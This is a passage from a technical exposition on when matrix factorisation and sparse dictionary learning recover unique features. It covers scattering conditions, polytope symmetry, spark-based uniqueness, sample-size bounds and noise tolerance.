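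This is much weaker than requiring all 1,024 corners, but the data must still extend some way towards every corner, because the hull has to reach the ball's surface in each corner's direction. For the corner (1, 1, …, 1), some data point's coordinates must add up to at least √k. The same holds for the other corners after we flip the signs of the coordinates to match. With ten features the required sum is 3.16, compared with 10 at the corner itself. With two features it is √2, and the octagon's points have the sum 1 + t, so the threshold is again t = √2 − 1.

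In a simulation with ten features, Tatli and Erdogan drew random points from a ball whose radius was 85% of the distance to the cube's corners, and moved any point outside the cube to the nearest point in it. Recovery improved as they added points and, in a separate test with 500 points, as they enlarged the ball. The data included no corners, but moving points into the cube set many coordinates to exactly −1 or 1. If we instead drew the points from a smooth distribution inside the cube, none would land exactly on a face, and no finite sample would meet the condition. The theorem therefore suits features that reach their limits, such as a pixel that is fully black or white, better than features that rarely approach them.

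### The older version for non-negative codes

The condition for polytopes generalises an earlier one for non-negative matrix factorisation. Non-negative codes have no upper limit, so they fill a cone instead of a polytope. In the version used by Fu and colleagues, the set of all non-negative combinations of the codes must contain the cone

C = {x : x₁ + … + x_k ≥ √(k−1) ‖x‖},

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. This is a round cone, like an ice-cream cone, centred on the direction (1, …, 1). It is the widest such cone that fits in the non-negative region, and it touches every face. With three features, its sides are about 35 degrees from its axis, and with ten, about 18 degrees. A tangency requirement again accompanies containment. In one form, which Vu Thanh and Gillis use, no rotated or reflected copy of the non-negative region may contain all the codes, except copies that only reorder the axes.

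The two versions can be compared by dividing each code by the sum of its entries. This turns the non-negative region into the simplex and the round cone into the ball inscribed in it. *The John Theorem for Simplex* (2010) proves that this ball is the largest-volume ellipsoid that fits inside the regular simplex. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (Vu Thanh, 2024) accordingly finds that the cone and polytope conditions are equivalent in this case.

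The proofs also match, except that Fu and colleagues replace the polar with the dual cone, the set of vectors whose inner product with every code is at least zero. Taking the dual cone also reverses inclusion, so containment implies that the length of each row of W is at most the sum of its entries. They scale each feature to sum to 1 across the data set, so the entries of each row of W also sum to 1, and each row has length at most 1. Hadamard's inequality and tangency then complete the proof as before.

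In a hyperspectral image with ten materials, each material must be absent from at least nine pixels. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) point out in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* that, in general, each of k features must have at least k − 1 zeros. The inscribed ball extends one ninth of the way from the centre of the simplex to each corner, and at that point the corner's material has a 20% share. Each material must therefore make up at least 20% of some pixel, compared with 100% under the pure-pixel assumption. These requirements are necessary for the condition but do not guarantee it.

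Vu Thanh gives an example in which containment holds but tangency fails. The codes are the six orderings of (⅓, ⅔, 0), which form a regular hexagon inside the triangle of three-feature codes. The triangle's inscribed circle fits inside the hexagon but touches all six of its sides, only three of which lie along the triangle. Rotating the hexagon by 180 degrees swaps its corners, so the codes stay inside the triangle, but (⅓, ⅔, 0) becomes (⅓, 0, ⅔). A data point that contained the first and second features now seems to contain the first and third. Vu Thanh uses the example for a model that restricts both the dictionary and the codes, but the two answers also tie under determinant maximisation because rotation preserves volume. Barbarino and colleagues describe such cases as pathological and note that tangency typically holds when containment does.

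### Unique answers without enough scatter

Latent vectors can fail the condition and still have a unique, correct answer. For example, the criterion returned the wrong basis for the octagon with t = 0.4, but adding the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the data corrects the answer. The data are still not sufficiently scattered, because the disc sticks out of the hull near the other two corners. But the new points rule out the row (1, 1)/1.4, whose inner product with (1, 1) is 1.43, above the limit of 1. This also rules out the turned basis, which needs both diagonal rows. The best remaining alternative pairs the other diagonal row with an axis row, and its determinant is only 0.71, compared with 1 for the true basis. A gap in the data in one direction allows one row to be too long, but the criterion returns a wrong basis only if its rows together span more volume than the true ones.

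Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, note that the earlier scattering conditions, including Tatli and Erdogan's, are only sufficient. They prove a necessary and sufficient condition for a related model, a small network that encodes data in non-negative units and reconstructs the data exactly. The network minimises the squared size of its activity and weights instead of maximising a determinant. It separates the true features if and only if the convex hull of the centred latent vectors contains a certain ellipsoid and touches it only along the axes.

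This ellipsoid depends on the covariance and minimum values of the features and on the angles between the atoms. If two atoms point in similar directions, the weight penalty pushes the network towards aligning its encodings of the two features. Depending on the signs involved, this can make the network mix features it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. The dictionary has no such influence under determinant maximisation, because it cancels out of the problem. A condition on the latent vectors alone is therefore enough for determinant maximisation but not for the weight penalty, even though both start from X = AS.

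Dorrell and colleagues apply a similar test to grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any point of a regular lattice. The cells come in groups, called modules, that differ in lattice spacing. They asked whether one could rotate the joint activity of two cells from different modules without making any activity negative. Their uniqueness condition held unless one lattice's frequency was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. In those cases, they found a rotated code that kept all activity non-negative, so the single-cell responses were not unique.

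### More spread is needed when there is noise

Near the threshold, the true basis scores only slightly better than the turned one. At t = 0.42, the octagon is sufficiently scattered, but the turned basis has a determinant of 0.992, so small errors in the data could reverse their ranking. Barbarino and colleagues cite a similar general result for the simplex, that for any noise level above zero, some sufficiently scattered data set has a minimum-volume solution far from the true one.

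They therefore require the codes to contain a wider cone. To define it, they replace √(k−1) in the definition of C with a smaller number p and keep only the part of the cone in the non-negative region. With ten features, p = 3 gives the original cone, and p = 1 gives the entire non-negative region, so the condition then requires a pure example of each feature. For any p strictly between these values, they prove that the atoms of the minimum-volume solution are close to the true ones if the noise is small enough.

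The guarantee weakens quickly as the spread decreases, and the permitted noise falls to zero as p approaches √(k−1). The permitted noise also shrinks in proportion to k^(−9/2), so doubling the number of features cuts it by a factor of about 23, other things being equal. The bound on the error in the atoms is proportional to the square root of the noise, so reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces the bound only tenfold. When the data contain nearly pure examples of every feature, a second theorem gives a bound that depends on the noise level itself rather than its square root, plus a term for how far the examples are from pure.

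## Which assumed shapes allow a unique answer?

Every polytope contains a largest ellipsoid, so we can apply the scatter condition to any of them, not only the cube. But some polytopes are so symmetric that several bases tie even when the latent vectors fill the whole shape.

### Four standard shapes

*Polytopic Matrix Factorization* begins with four polytopes, each of which expresses a different assumption about k features.

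| Shape | Constraint | Assumption | Corners | Faces | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | every sᵢ between −1 and 1 | all features can be large at once | 2ᵏ | 2k | order, signs |
| ℓ1 ball | \|s₁\| + … + \|s_k\| ≤ 1 | few features are large at once | 2k | 2ᵏ | order, signs |
| Non-negative cube | every sᵢ between 0 and 1 | as for the cube, without negative values | 2ᵏ | 2k | order |
| Non-negative ℓ1 ball | sᵢ ≥ 0 and s₁ + … + s_k ≤ 1 | as for the ℓ1 ball, without negative values | k + 1 | k + 1 | order |

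The ℓ1 ball (a diamond in two dimensions) limits the sum of the features' absolute values to 1. If one feature is at 1, all the others must be zero. This limit favours sparse codes but doesn't force them, since ten features can all be active at 0.1. The two non-negative shapes remove the sign ambiguity, because flipping a feature's sign would make its values negative.

Sparse data meet the scatter condition for the ℓ1 ball more easily than dense data. With ten features, the shape has 1,024 faces, and its inscribed ball touches all of them, so the hull of the data must lie flat against each face. That takes at least ten points per face, or 10,240 if a point is counted once for each face it lies on. A boundary point with all ten features active lies on only one face. One with three active features lies on 128, because the signs of the seven zeros are free, and one with a single active feature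 lies on 512. The data therefore need at least 10,240 points if all ten features are active in each, 80 points if three are, or the 20 corners if only one is. An earlier theorem for this shape required all 20 corners.

The non-negative ℓ1 ball has only eleven faces when there are ten features. Each feature must be zero in at least ten data points, and the features must sum to 1 in at least ten points. The largest ellipsoid in this shape is not a ball, so Tatli and Erdogan calculate it separately. By their formula, each feature must reach at least 2/11, or about 0.18, in some data point.

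### How the proof changes for the ℓ1 ball

The proof for the cube bounded the length of each row of W separately, but that bound is too weak for the ℓ1 ball. The inscribed ball has radius 1/√k, so its polar has radius √k. For k = 10, ten rows of length √10 could have a determinant as large as 100,000. The proof therefore has to use the limit that the ℓ1 ball places on all the coordinates together.

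The sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries is its largest signed sum, where a signed sum adds the entries after choosing a plus or minus for each. So Ws lies in the ℓ1 ball exactly when every signed sum of its entries is at most 1. Each signed sum of the entries is the inner product of s with the sum of the rows of W taken with the same signs. Every signed sum of the rows therefore lies in the polar of the data's hull, and by containment its length is at most √k.

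Now average the squared lengths of these signed sums over all 2ᵏ choices of signs. The cross terms cancel and leave the sum of the squared row lengths, which is therefore at most k. Since the squared lengths average at most 1, their product is also at most 1, and Hadamard's inequality again gives |det W| ≤ 1. The identity matrix reaches this bound, so an optimal W must be orthogonal. (Tatli and Erdogan obtain the same bound from the singular values of W.)

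When W is orthogonal, every signed sum of its rows has length √k. By the tangency condition, the only points of the hull's polar with that length are the corners of a cube, whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, so every signed sum is one of these corners. If the signs match the entries of a given column of W, the signed sum's coordinate in that column's position is the sum of the absolute values of the column's entries, which must therefore equal 1. The squares of those entries also sum to 1 because W is orthogonal, so only one entry can be non-zero. This holds for every column, which completes the proof that W only reorders the features and flips signs.

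### The symmetry theorem

Tatli and Erdogan call a polytope identifiable if determinant maximisation recovers the true features, up to order and sign, from every sufficiently scattered set of latent vectors in it. They prove that a polytope is identifiable exactly when every linear map that takes it onto itself is a signed permutation, meaning that it only reorders the features and flips signs.

A regular hexagon centred on zero, with one corner at (1, 0), shows why symmetries other than signed permutations prevent a unique answer. Rotating the hexagon by 60 degrees maps it onto itself and changes neither the volume nor the fit. But the latent vector (1, 0), which contained only the first feature, becomes (0.5, 0.87), which contains both. More data can't show which basis is correct, because the rotation keeps every possible latent vector inside the hexagon. The hexagon has twelve linear symmetries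 and only four of them are signed permutations, so three different bases are equally optimal.

The same argument applies to any polytope with an unwanted symmetry. A symmetry permutes a finite set of corners, so repeating it enough times returns every corner to its starting place. Its determinant is therefore 1 or −1, so the alternative factorisation has the same volume as the true one.

For the other direction, let E be the largest ellipsoid in the polytope P, and let W be an optimal matrix. The hull of the true latent vectors contains E. Since W maps that hull into P, the image of E under W is an ellipsoid inside P, and its volume is |det W| times the volume of E. The identity matrix is always allowed, so |det W| is at least 1 and the image is at least as large as E. P has only one largest ellipsoid, so W must map E onto itself.

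By tangency, the original hull touches E only where P does. The new hull lies between E and P, so it must touch E everywhere P does. W maps the original hull's contact points onto the new hull's, so the two sets are the same size. Both must therefore equal the set of points where P touches E, and W permutes those points. Each face of P is tangent to E at one of them, so W also permutes the faces and maps P onto itself. If only signed permutations map P onto itself, W is a signed permutation. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) applies the same principle to certain nonlinear generative models, assuming among other things that no affine change of the latent coordinates maps the latent distribution onto itself.

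This proof uses the full tangency condition, which requires every face of P to touch E, so trimming the shape slightly to break an unwanted symmetry doesn't help. If we snip a small piece off the hexagon's corner at (1, 0), the only symmetry left, apart from the identity, is a reflection that flips the sign of the second feature. The trimmed hexagon passes the symmetry test, but its new face doesn't touch the inscribed disc, so no data set can meet the full condition. Ties can also remain, because if the data fill a hexagon with all six corners snipped equally, rotating them by 60 degrees keeps them inside the hexagon with one snipped corner.

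Vu Thanh notes that the square is the only regular polygon centred on zero that passes the symmetry test. It passes only if its sides or diagonals are parallel to the axes, because otherwise some of its reflections mix the two features.

The theorem covers only linear symmetries, because the model X = AS has no offset. If we also had to estimate an unknown offset, as a sparse autoencoder does, we would have to count symmetries that shift the latent vectors. The cube would still allow a unique answer, because its extra symmetries only flip features, replacing sᵢ with 1 − sᵢ. The non-negative ℓ1 ball would not, because its corner at zero would become interchangeable with the others. We could then replace the first feature with 1 − s₁ − … − s_k without changing the fit or the volume.

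### Shapes that mix attributes

A polytope can also treat its features differently. Tatli and Erdogan give an example with three features, in which s₁ and s₂ can have either sign, s₃ lies between 0 and 1, and

|s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1 and |s₂| + s₃ ≤ 1.

Suppose three features satisfy |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1, |s₂| + s₃ ≤ 1 and s₃ ≥ 0, so that the first and third can both be at full strength, but only when the second is zero. The six corners of this polytope are (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (±1, 0, 1). The linear maps that permute these corners change at most the signs of s₁ and s₂, so the polytope is identifiable.

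To test the theorem on this shape, Tatli and Erdogan constructed data to be sufficiently scattered. They started from the seven corners of the shape's polar, added random points strictly inside the polar of its largest ellipsoid, and converted the hull of these points back into a set of latent vectors. Over 100 runs with random dictionaries and several levels of noise, the results agreed with the theorem.

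A small change to the assumptions can make a mixed shape fail. Suppose that the first two features share a budget and the third ranges freely between −1 and 1:

|s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1 and |s₃| ≤ 1.

This looks harmless, but the diamond formed by the first two features is a square in disguise. The first constraint is equivalent to requiring that s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The shape is therefore a box whose three natural coordinates are s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂ and s₃, and we can exchange any two of them. Exchanging s₁ + s₂ with s₃ gives the new features

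(s₁ − s₂ + s₃)/2, (−s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/2 and s₁ + s₂.

All three are mixtures, yet they fit the same data with the same volume. (This map is also a counterexample to a lemma in Vu Thanh's thesis that every such symmetry preserves lengths, but the symmetry theorem doesn't depend on that lemma.) The shape becomes identifiable if the third feature can't be negative, because zero is then at the centre of one face of the box, and a linear map has to keep it there. It also becomes identifiable if three features share the budget instead of two, because the ℓ1 ball in three dimensions is an octahedron, not a box.

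Because such failures are hard to spot by eye, Bozkurt and Erdogan (2022), in *On Identifiable Polytope Characterization for Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, developed an automatic test. Trying every permutation of the corners soon becomes impossible, since twelve corners already have 479 million permutations. Their test instead turns the question into one about graphs:

1. Put the m corners in the columns of a matrix V and compute C = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹V. Its entries are the inner products between corners, after a change of coordinates that turns every linear symmetry into a rotation or reflection.
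2. Draw a graph with one node per corner and an edge between every two nodes. Colour the edge between corners i and j according to the entry Cᵢⱼ.
3. Use standard software to find permutations of the nodes that preserve all the colours. These are exactly the permutations that come from linear symmetries of the polytope.
4. Convert the permutations back into matrices and check that each is a signed permutation.

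The software returns at most m − 1 generators, which can be multiplied to produce all the other symmetries. A product of signed permutations is also a signed permutation, so checking the generators is enough to determine whether every symmetry is a signed permutation.

For the ℓ1 ball in three dimensions, C is −½ for opposite corners and 0 for all other pairs, so the graph has two colours. Of the 720 permutations of the six corners, 48 keep opposite corners opposite, and these correspond to the 48 signed permutations of three features. The hexagon fails the test because moving every corner one place round preserves the colours, but the matching matrix is a 60-degree rotation, which is not a signed permutation.

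Bozkurt and Erdogan ran the test on 6,000 random polytopes with up to ten features, choosing at random which features were non-negative and which groups shared a budget. It classified 96% as identifiable. Unwanted symmetry is therefore uncommon in shapes of this kind, though regular assumptions are more likely to produce it than random ones. For example, four signed features in two separate pairs, each with its own budget, form another rotated box. The test checks only symmetry, so a polytope could pass even if one of its faces does not touch the largest ellipsoid, as in the trimmed hexagon.

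### Constraining both factors

Vu Thanh studies a version that restricts the dictionary A as well as the latent vectors. The latent vectors must still lie in a polytope, and each row of A, which lists how strongly one data dimension (such as a pixel) appears in each atom, must lie in a second polytope. Under the right conditions, only one exact factorisation satisfies both constraints, up to order and sign, so this version needs no volume criterion.

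The proof applies the ellipsoid argument twice. Another factorisation has the form (AW⁻¹)(WS). If the true latent vectors are sufficiently scattered in their polytope, W maps the largest ellipsoid inside that polytope into the same polytope, so |det W| is at most 1. If the rows of A are also sufficiently scattered in their own polytope, the same reasoning applies to W⁻¹, so |det W| is at least 1. Therefore |det W| = 1, and the rest of the symmetry proof still holds. The second constraint replaces the volume maximisation used in the earlier proof.

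Both factors must satisfy containment, but only one has to satisfy tangency and lie in a polytope without unwanted symmetries. A hexagon can therefore be a valid shape for the latent vectors if the rows of the dictionary are sufficiently scattered in a square aligned with the axes. The theorem covers non-negative matrix factorisation if we rescale both factors to lie in simplices. It also covers a model with upper and lower limits on every entry of both factors, for which Vu Thanh knew of no earlier uniqueness result.

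Vu Thanh's specialised theorem, for codes in a simplex and dictionary entries between 0 and 1, requires less spread in the dictionary rows than the general theorem. He gives six rows, with entries of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, that are spread widely enough for the specialised theorem but not for the general one.

### One data set, two unique answers

We can use the symmetry theorem to check whether an assumed shape can give a unique answer, but not whether the assumption is true. In the four-corner example, the points (±1, ±1) have one unique answer if we assume a square and another, with axes turned by 45 degrees, if we assume the ℓ1 ball.

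We can't use the scatter condition to choose between the square and the ℓ1 ball, because in each case the latent vectors are the corners of the assumed shape and therefore meet its condition. We can't use volume either, because it depends on the size we assume for each shape. Doubling the size of the ℓ1 ball would raise its objective from 4 to 64, above the square's 16, without changing the directions of the atoms.

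With three or more features, the data can sometimes rule out one of these two shapes. If both scatter conditions held for the same data, both inscribed balls would correspond to the largest ellipsoid inside the hull of the data, which is unique. With k features, this ellipsoid would have to touch the hull at 2k points under the cube assumption and at 2ᵏ points under the ℓ1 assumption. These numbers are equal only when k is one or two. For larger k they differ (20 and 1,024 for ten features), so at most one of the conditions can hold.

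But this doesn't always settle the choice among polytopes. Adding a third feature, with values 0 and 1, to the four-point example gives eight data points. One analyst assumes that the first two features range freely between −1 and 1, and another assumes that the sum of their absolute values is capped. Both assume that the third lies between 0 and 1. Both shapes are identifiable, and each analyst fits the data exactly with latent vectors that are the corners of the assumed shape, but their axes for the first two features still differ by 45 degrees.

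The freedom is greatest for shapes whose only linear symmetry is the identity. Suppose P is such a polytope and the latent vectors S are sufficiently scattered in it. For any invertible W, the identity is also the only linear symmetry of the polytope WP, and the vectors WS are sufficiently scattered in WP. Every basis is therefore the unique answer for some assumed shape.

The answer also depends on the assumed shape in real data, where the fits are not exact. Vu Thanh factorised 500 images of handwritten digits into ten atoms. Plain non-negative factorisation returned fragments of digits. When the atoms' pixel values had to lie between 0 and 1 and each image's coefficients had to sum to 1, most of the atoms looked like whole digits, and an 8 became a weighted sum of a 5, a 3 and a slanted 1. Raising the upper limit on the pixel values gradually turned the whole digits back into fragments.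 The relative error was 59.0% for the fragments and 61.6% for the whole digits. This small gap is not evidence for the fragments, because the looser model can always fit at least as well.

Tatli and Erdogan applied the ℓ1 assumption to small patches of natural photographs and obtained atoms that look like short edges at various angles, similar to those from a well-known earlier method. That method also assumes sparse codes, so the agreement doesn't test that assumption.

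Comparing models on data they have not seen is fairer, since a looser shape no longer has an automatic advantage. Vu Thanh compared bounded atoms, non-negative factors and unconstrained factors in this way, using a million film ratings. With 100 features, the bounded model overfitted least, with a typical error of 0.89 rating points, compared with 0.92 and 0.99 for the other two. But when each model used its best number of features, the errors were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.87, so prediction gave almost no reason to prefer one set of features over another.

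## When does sparsity alone fix the features?

We can also find a unique basis without a polytope or volume maximisation by assuming that each data point uses few features and choosing the dictionary whose codes have the fewest non-zeros. In the four-corner example, this picks the axes turned by 45 degrees, because each code then has one non-zero instead of two. The sizes of the coefficients don't matter, so we don't need to know their limits, but the method relies on the true codes being sparse. If the square's axes were the true ones in this example, counting non-zeros would always return the wrong features.

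### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose first that we know the dictionary. If it is overcomplete, every data point has infinitely many codes, but perhaps only one of them is sparse. Whether the sparse code is unique depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. The three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have spark 3, because no two of them are parallel and any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

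If the spark exceeds 2s, no data point has two different codes with at most s non-zeros each. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose that c and c′ are two such codes for the same data point, so Ac = Ac′ and A(c − c′) = 0.
2. The difference c − c′ has at most 2s non-zeros, since each code contributes at most s.
3. If the difference were not zero, its non-zero entries would give a linear dependence among at most 2s atoms, which the spark rules out. So c = c′.

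The condition is also necessary for every sparse code to be unique. If some 2s or fewer atoms are dependent, we can rearrange the dependence so that each side of the equation has at most s terms, which gives one data point two sparse codes. With the three atoms in the plane, one-feature codes are unique, so (0, 0, 1) is the only code for (1, 1) with a single non-zero, but two-feature codes are not unique. For example, the point (2, 1) has the codes (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 2).

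An overcomplete dictionary in m dimensions has a spark of at most m + 1, and atoms with random entries reach this limit with probability one. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives the example of 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. The spark is 101, so any code with 50 or fewer non-zeros is the sparsest one for its data point. If all the atoms are linearly independent, as in a complete dictionary of full rank, every code is unique, sparse or not.

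The condition is hard to check for a given dictionary because computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, is easier to compute. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, but this bound can be very loose. For the 200 random atoms, μ was 0.424, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one non-zero. In Bruckstein and colleagues' simulations, two standard algorithms still found the sparsest code with up to 26 non-zeros.

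### How subspaces isolate single atoms

Now suppose the dictionary is also unknown. If every data point uses only one feature, k points are enough, one for each feature. The points lie on k different lines through zero, and any other dictionary with k atoms and one-feature codes must put one atom on each line.

With two features per point, the data lie on planes instead of lines, and the planes meet along the atoms. Take the atoms (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). In every point built from the first two atoms, the third coordinate is the sum of the other two. In every point built from the first and third atoms, the first coordinate is the sum of the other two. Only multiples of (1, 0, 1) satisfy both equations, so the two planes meet along the first atom, even if no data point contains that feature alone.

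The support of a code is the set of features that are non-zero in it. If the spark exceeds 2s, the subspaces spanned by two supports of size s intersect exactly in the subspace spanned by their shared features. This is because a vector in both subspaces has a sparse code on each support, and the spark condition forces the two codes to be equal, so only shared features can be non-zero in them.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turn this into a proof by induction. Suppose that every subspace spanned by s true atoms is also spanned by some s atoms of a rival dictionary. Intersecting pairs of these subspaces shows that the two dictionaries also share the subspaces spanned by s − 1 atoms, then s − 2, and so on to single atoms. The dictionaries can then differ only in the order and scale of their atoms. The proof must still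 show that the data force a rival to have the same subspaces, and this step depends on the number of data points.

### How many data points the proofs need

Any two data points lie in some plane through zero, so they are no evidence that the plane means anything. A third point in the same plane is. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, accordingly ask for s + 1 points from each support of size s, with no accidental dependences among them. There are (k choose s) such supports, so the total is

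(s + 1) × (k choose s).

With 4,096 atoms and 40 non-zeros, there are C(4096, 40) ≈ 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports. At 41 data points per support, the total is about 1.3 × 10⁹⁸. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 × 10⁹ activations.

The theorem also assumes that no other s-dimensional subspace contains s + 1 of the points. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that this nearly assumes the conclusion, since an alternative dictionary would need such subspaces. Hillar and Sommer showed that the assumption holds with probability one if the coefficients are random. They also proved a version without randomness, which requires of the alternative dictionary only that its codes have at most s non-zeros.

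That version relies on the pigeonhole principle. Suppose there are s × (k choose s) points from one true support. The rival has only (k choose s) supports, so at least s of the points must share one. If every set of s points is linearly independent, those s points span the whole true subspace, and the rival's subspace must equal it. The argument needs this many points for each true support, so the total is s × (k choose s)².

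Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, found that most supports need not occur. It is enough that each feature is the only one shared by all the supports that contain it, and that every feature belongs to the same number of supports. For example, we can arrange the k features in a circle and use only the k runs of s consecutive features. If s² = k, we can instead arrange them in a square grid and use only the rows and columns, which gives 128 supports for 4,096 features and 64 non-zeros.

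The table compares the totals, writing N for (k choose s).

| Theorem | Supports needed | Data points | k = 100, s = 5 | k = 4,096, s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues; Hillar and Sommer, random codes | N | (s + 1)N | 5 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, without randomness | N | sN² | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, circle | k | k((s − 1)N + 1) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

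The circle reduces the number of supports from about 10⁹⁶ to 4,096, but each support still needs an enormous number of points because the rival's codes may use any support. If we could also limit the rival's codes to a moderate number of supports, a moderate number of points would be enough.

Sun and Huang call sample sizes of this kind too large to be practical. They are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the chance of success approached one with a small fraction of the samples required for the guarantee. Hillar and Sommer describe a test on photographs in which a random matrix compressed small image patches to half their size. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like atoms that the usual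 method finds, so the codes were right.

Nobody knows the true number of features in advance, so Garfinkle and Hillar also consider what happens if we assume too many. If each feature belongs to r supports, the theorem guarantees recovery of r − 1 fewer true atoms for each extra atom we assume. With 4,096 features, 64 non-zeros and 50 extra atoms, the grid still guarantees 4,046 true atoms, and the circle guarantees 946. The spark condition can also be relaxed, because the atoms in any two supports only have to be linearly independent if both supports actually occur.

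If a recovered dictionary and its codes meet the theorem's conditions, no other dictionary of the same size fits the data with at most s non-zeros per point. The recovered features must then be the true ones, unless some true codes have more than s non-zeros or the true dictionary is larger. The volume criterion's scatter test gives no such guarantee, because in the octagon example the recovered latent vectors could pass it when the true ones did not. However, the theorem's conditions cannot be checked efficiently in general.

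### Far fewer points for complete dictionaries

Cohen and Gillis greatly reduce the count for dictionaries whose atoms are all linearly independent. They consider only the k hyperplanes that each contain all the atoms but one. A data point lies on the hyperplane that omits an atom exactly when its coefficient for that atom is zero, so a point whose code has at most s non-zeros lies on at least k − s of the hyperplanes. The k − 1 hyperplanes that contain an atom meet along that atom's direction, so it is enough to identify the k hyperplanes instead of (k choose s) smaller subspaces.

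Three points on each hyperplane are not always enough, even in three dimensions. Let the true atoms be the three axes, and take these nine points:

| Zero coordinate | Data points |
|---|---|
| first | (0, 1, −1), (0, 3, −2), (0, 2, −3) |
| second | (1, 0, −1), (3, 0, −1), (2, 0, −1) |
| third | (1, −1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (3, −1, 0) |

The atoms (1, −2, 1), (1, 1, −2) and (5, −1, −1) also fit all nine points with two non-zeros each, because the points lie on three other planes. For example, the first point in each row lies on the plane where the coordinates sum to zero. Cohen and Gillis used an arrangement of this kind to refute an earlier theorem by Georgiev and colleagues. Such coincidences have probability zero in random data. Here, a tenth point, (0, 1, 1), rules out the rival atoms because it needs all three of them, and the dictionary is then unique.

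Suppose that a rival's hyperplanes do not include a true hyperplane H, and that any k − 1 of the data points on H are independent. Each rival hyperplane can contain at most k − 2 of those points, since k − 1 of them would span H. The k rival hyperplanes therefore contain them at most k(k − 2) times, counting repeats. Because the rival's codes are also sparse, every point must lie on at least k − s rival hyperplanes, so H can hold at most k(k − 2)/(k − s) points. Having more points than this on H is therefore always enough to force every sparse factorisation to include H.

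Each data point counts towards at least k − s true hyperplanes, so the total number of points needed is of order k³/(k − s)². With 100 features and 90 used by each point, that is about 10,000 points, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁵ under the earlier formula. Cohen and Gillis show that when each code has only one zero, a guarantee for all data sets requires on the order of k³ points.

No data set can meet the theorem's conditions with 4,096 features and 40 non-zeros, even though the formula gives a figure of about 4,176 points. Each hyperplane would need 4,135 points, with any 4,095 of them independent. At most 4,094 of those points can be zero on any one other feature, yet each point is zero on at least 4,055 of the other 4,095 features. The hyperplane can therefore hold at most 4,095 × 4,094 / 4,055 points, which rounds down to 4,134, one fewer than required. The theorem is better suited to codes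 in which a sizeable share of the features is active.

For very sparse codes, results that assume random coefficients fill the gap. Cohen and Gillis cite work showing that roughly k log k random samples suffice for a complete dictionary when the number of non-zeros is at most of order √k, and that an efficient algorithm then finds the answer. For 4,096 features, k log k is about 34,000. None of this carries over directly to overcomplete dictionaries, where the number of hyperplanes that atoms can span is itself combinatorial. (The next section covers a criterion for that case that replaces the count of non-zeros with ℓ1 norms and adds a volume.)

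### Features that always occur together

No amount of data helps if the supports are not varied enough. Suppose that every data point containing feature 1 also contains feature 2. For any number t,

c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ = c₁(a₁ + ta₂) + (c₂ − tc₁)a₂,

so we can replace the atom a₁ with a₁ + ta₂. Points without feature 1 keep their old codes. Points with it already used both features, so their codes gain no non-zeros. The first atom can therefore point in infinitely many directions, which means that Garfinkle and Hillar's requirement on shared features is necessary for uniqueness as well as part of a sufficient condition.

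If one feature implies another but not the reverse, the implied feature's atom can still be unique. Suppose every text about Nadal is also about tennis, but some texts about tennis are about other players. Those texts can fix the tennis direction, but the Nadal direction may include any amount of tennis. If the two features always occur together, neither atom is unique, and the data determine at most the plane that contains them.

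Counting non-zeros can favour the wrong answer. If Nadal and tennis always have equal strength when both are active, a merged atom a₁ + a₂ describes each such text with one non-zero instead of two. Each text about Nadal's charity work then needs one more non-zero, but each tennis text needs one fewer, so the merged atom gives the smaller total as long as the tennis texts are in the majority. The uniqueness theorems exclude this case by requiring the strengths within a support to vary, so that any s codes on the same support are independent. One example of tree alone and one of sidewalk alone are therefore not enough to separate the two features.

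### The version that tolerates noise

The spark condition only depends on whether atoms are linearly independent, which is too crude for real data. The atoms (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are independent, but the data point (1, 0.005) is within 0.005 of both. If noise can move a point that far, we can't tell which of the two features is present.

The restricted isometry property strengthens the condition. It requires a number δ below 1 such that every vector d with at most 2s non-zeros satisfies

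(1 − δ)‖d‖² ≤ ‖Ad‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖d‖².

If the spark is above 2s, Ad is zero for such a vector only when d is zero. The restricted isometry property with a moderate δ also prevents Ad from being much shorter than d. If two sparse codes both reproduce a data point to within an error η, then A maps their difference to a vector of length at most 2η, so the codes differ by at most 2η/√(1 − δ). For δ = 0.5 this bound is 2.8η. For the two nearly parallel atoms, δ is at least 0.99995, so the bound is at least about 283η. Bruckstein and colleagues give the same bound with μ(2s − 1) in place of δ, which is easier to compute but usually gives a looser bound.

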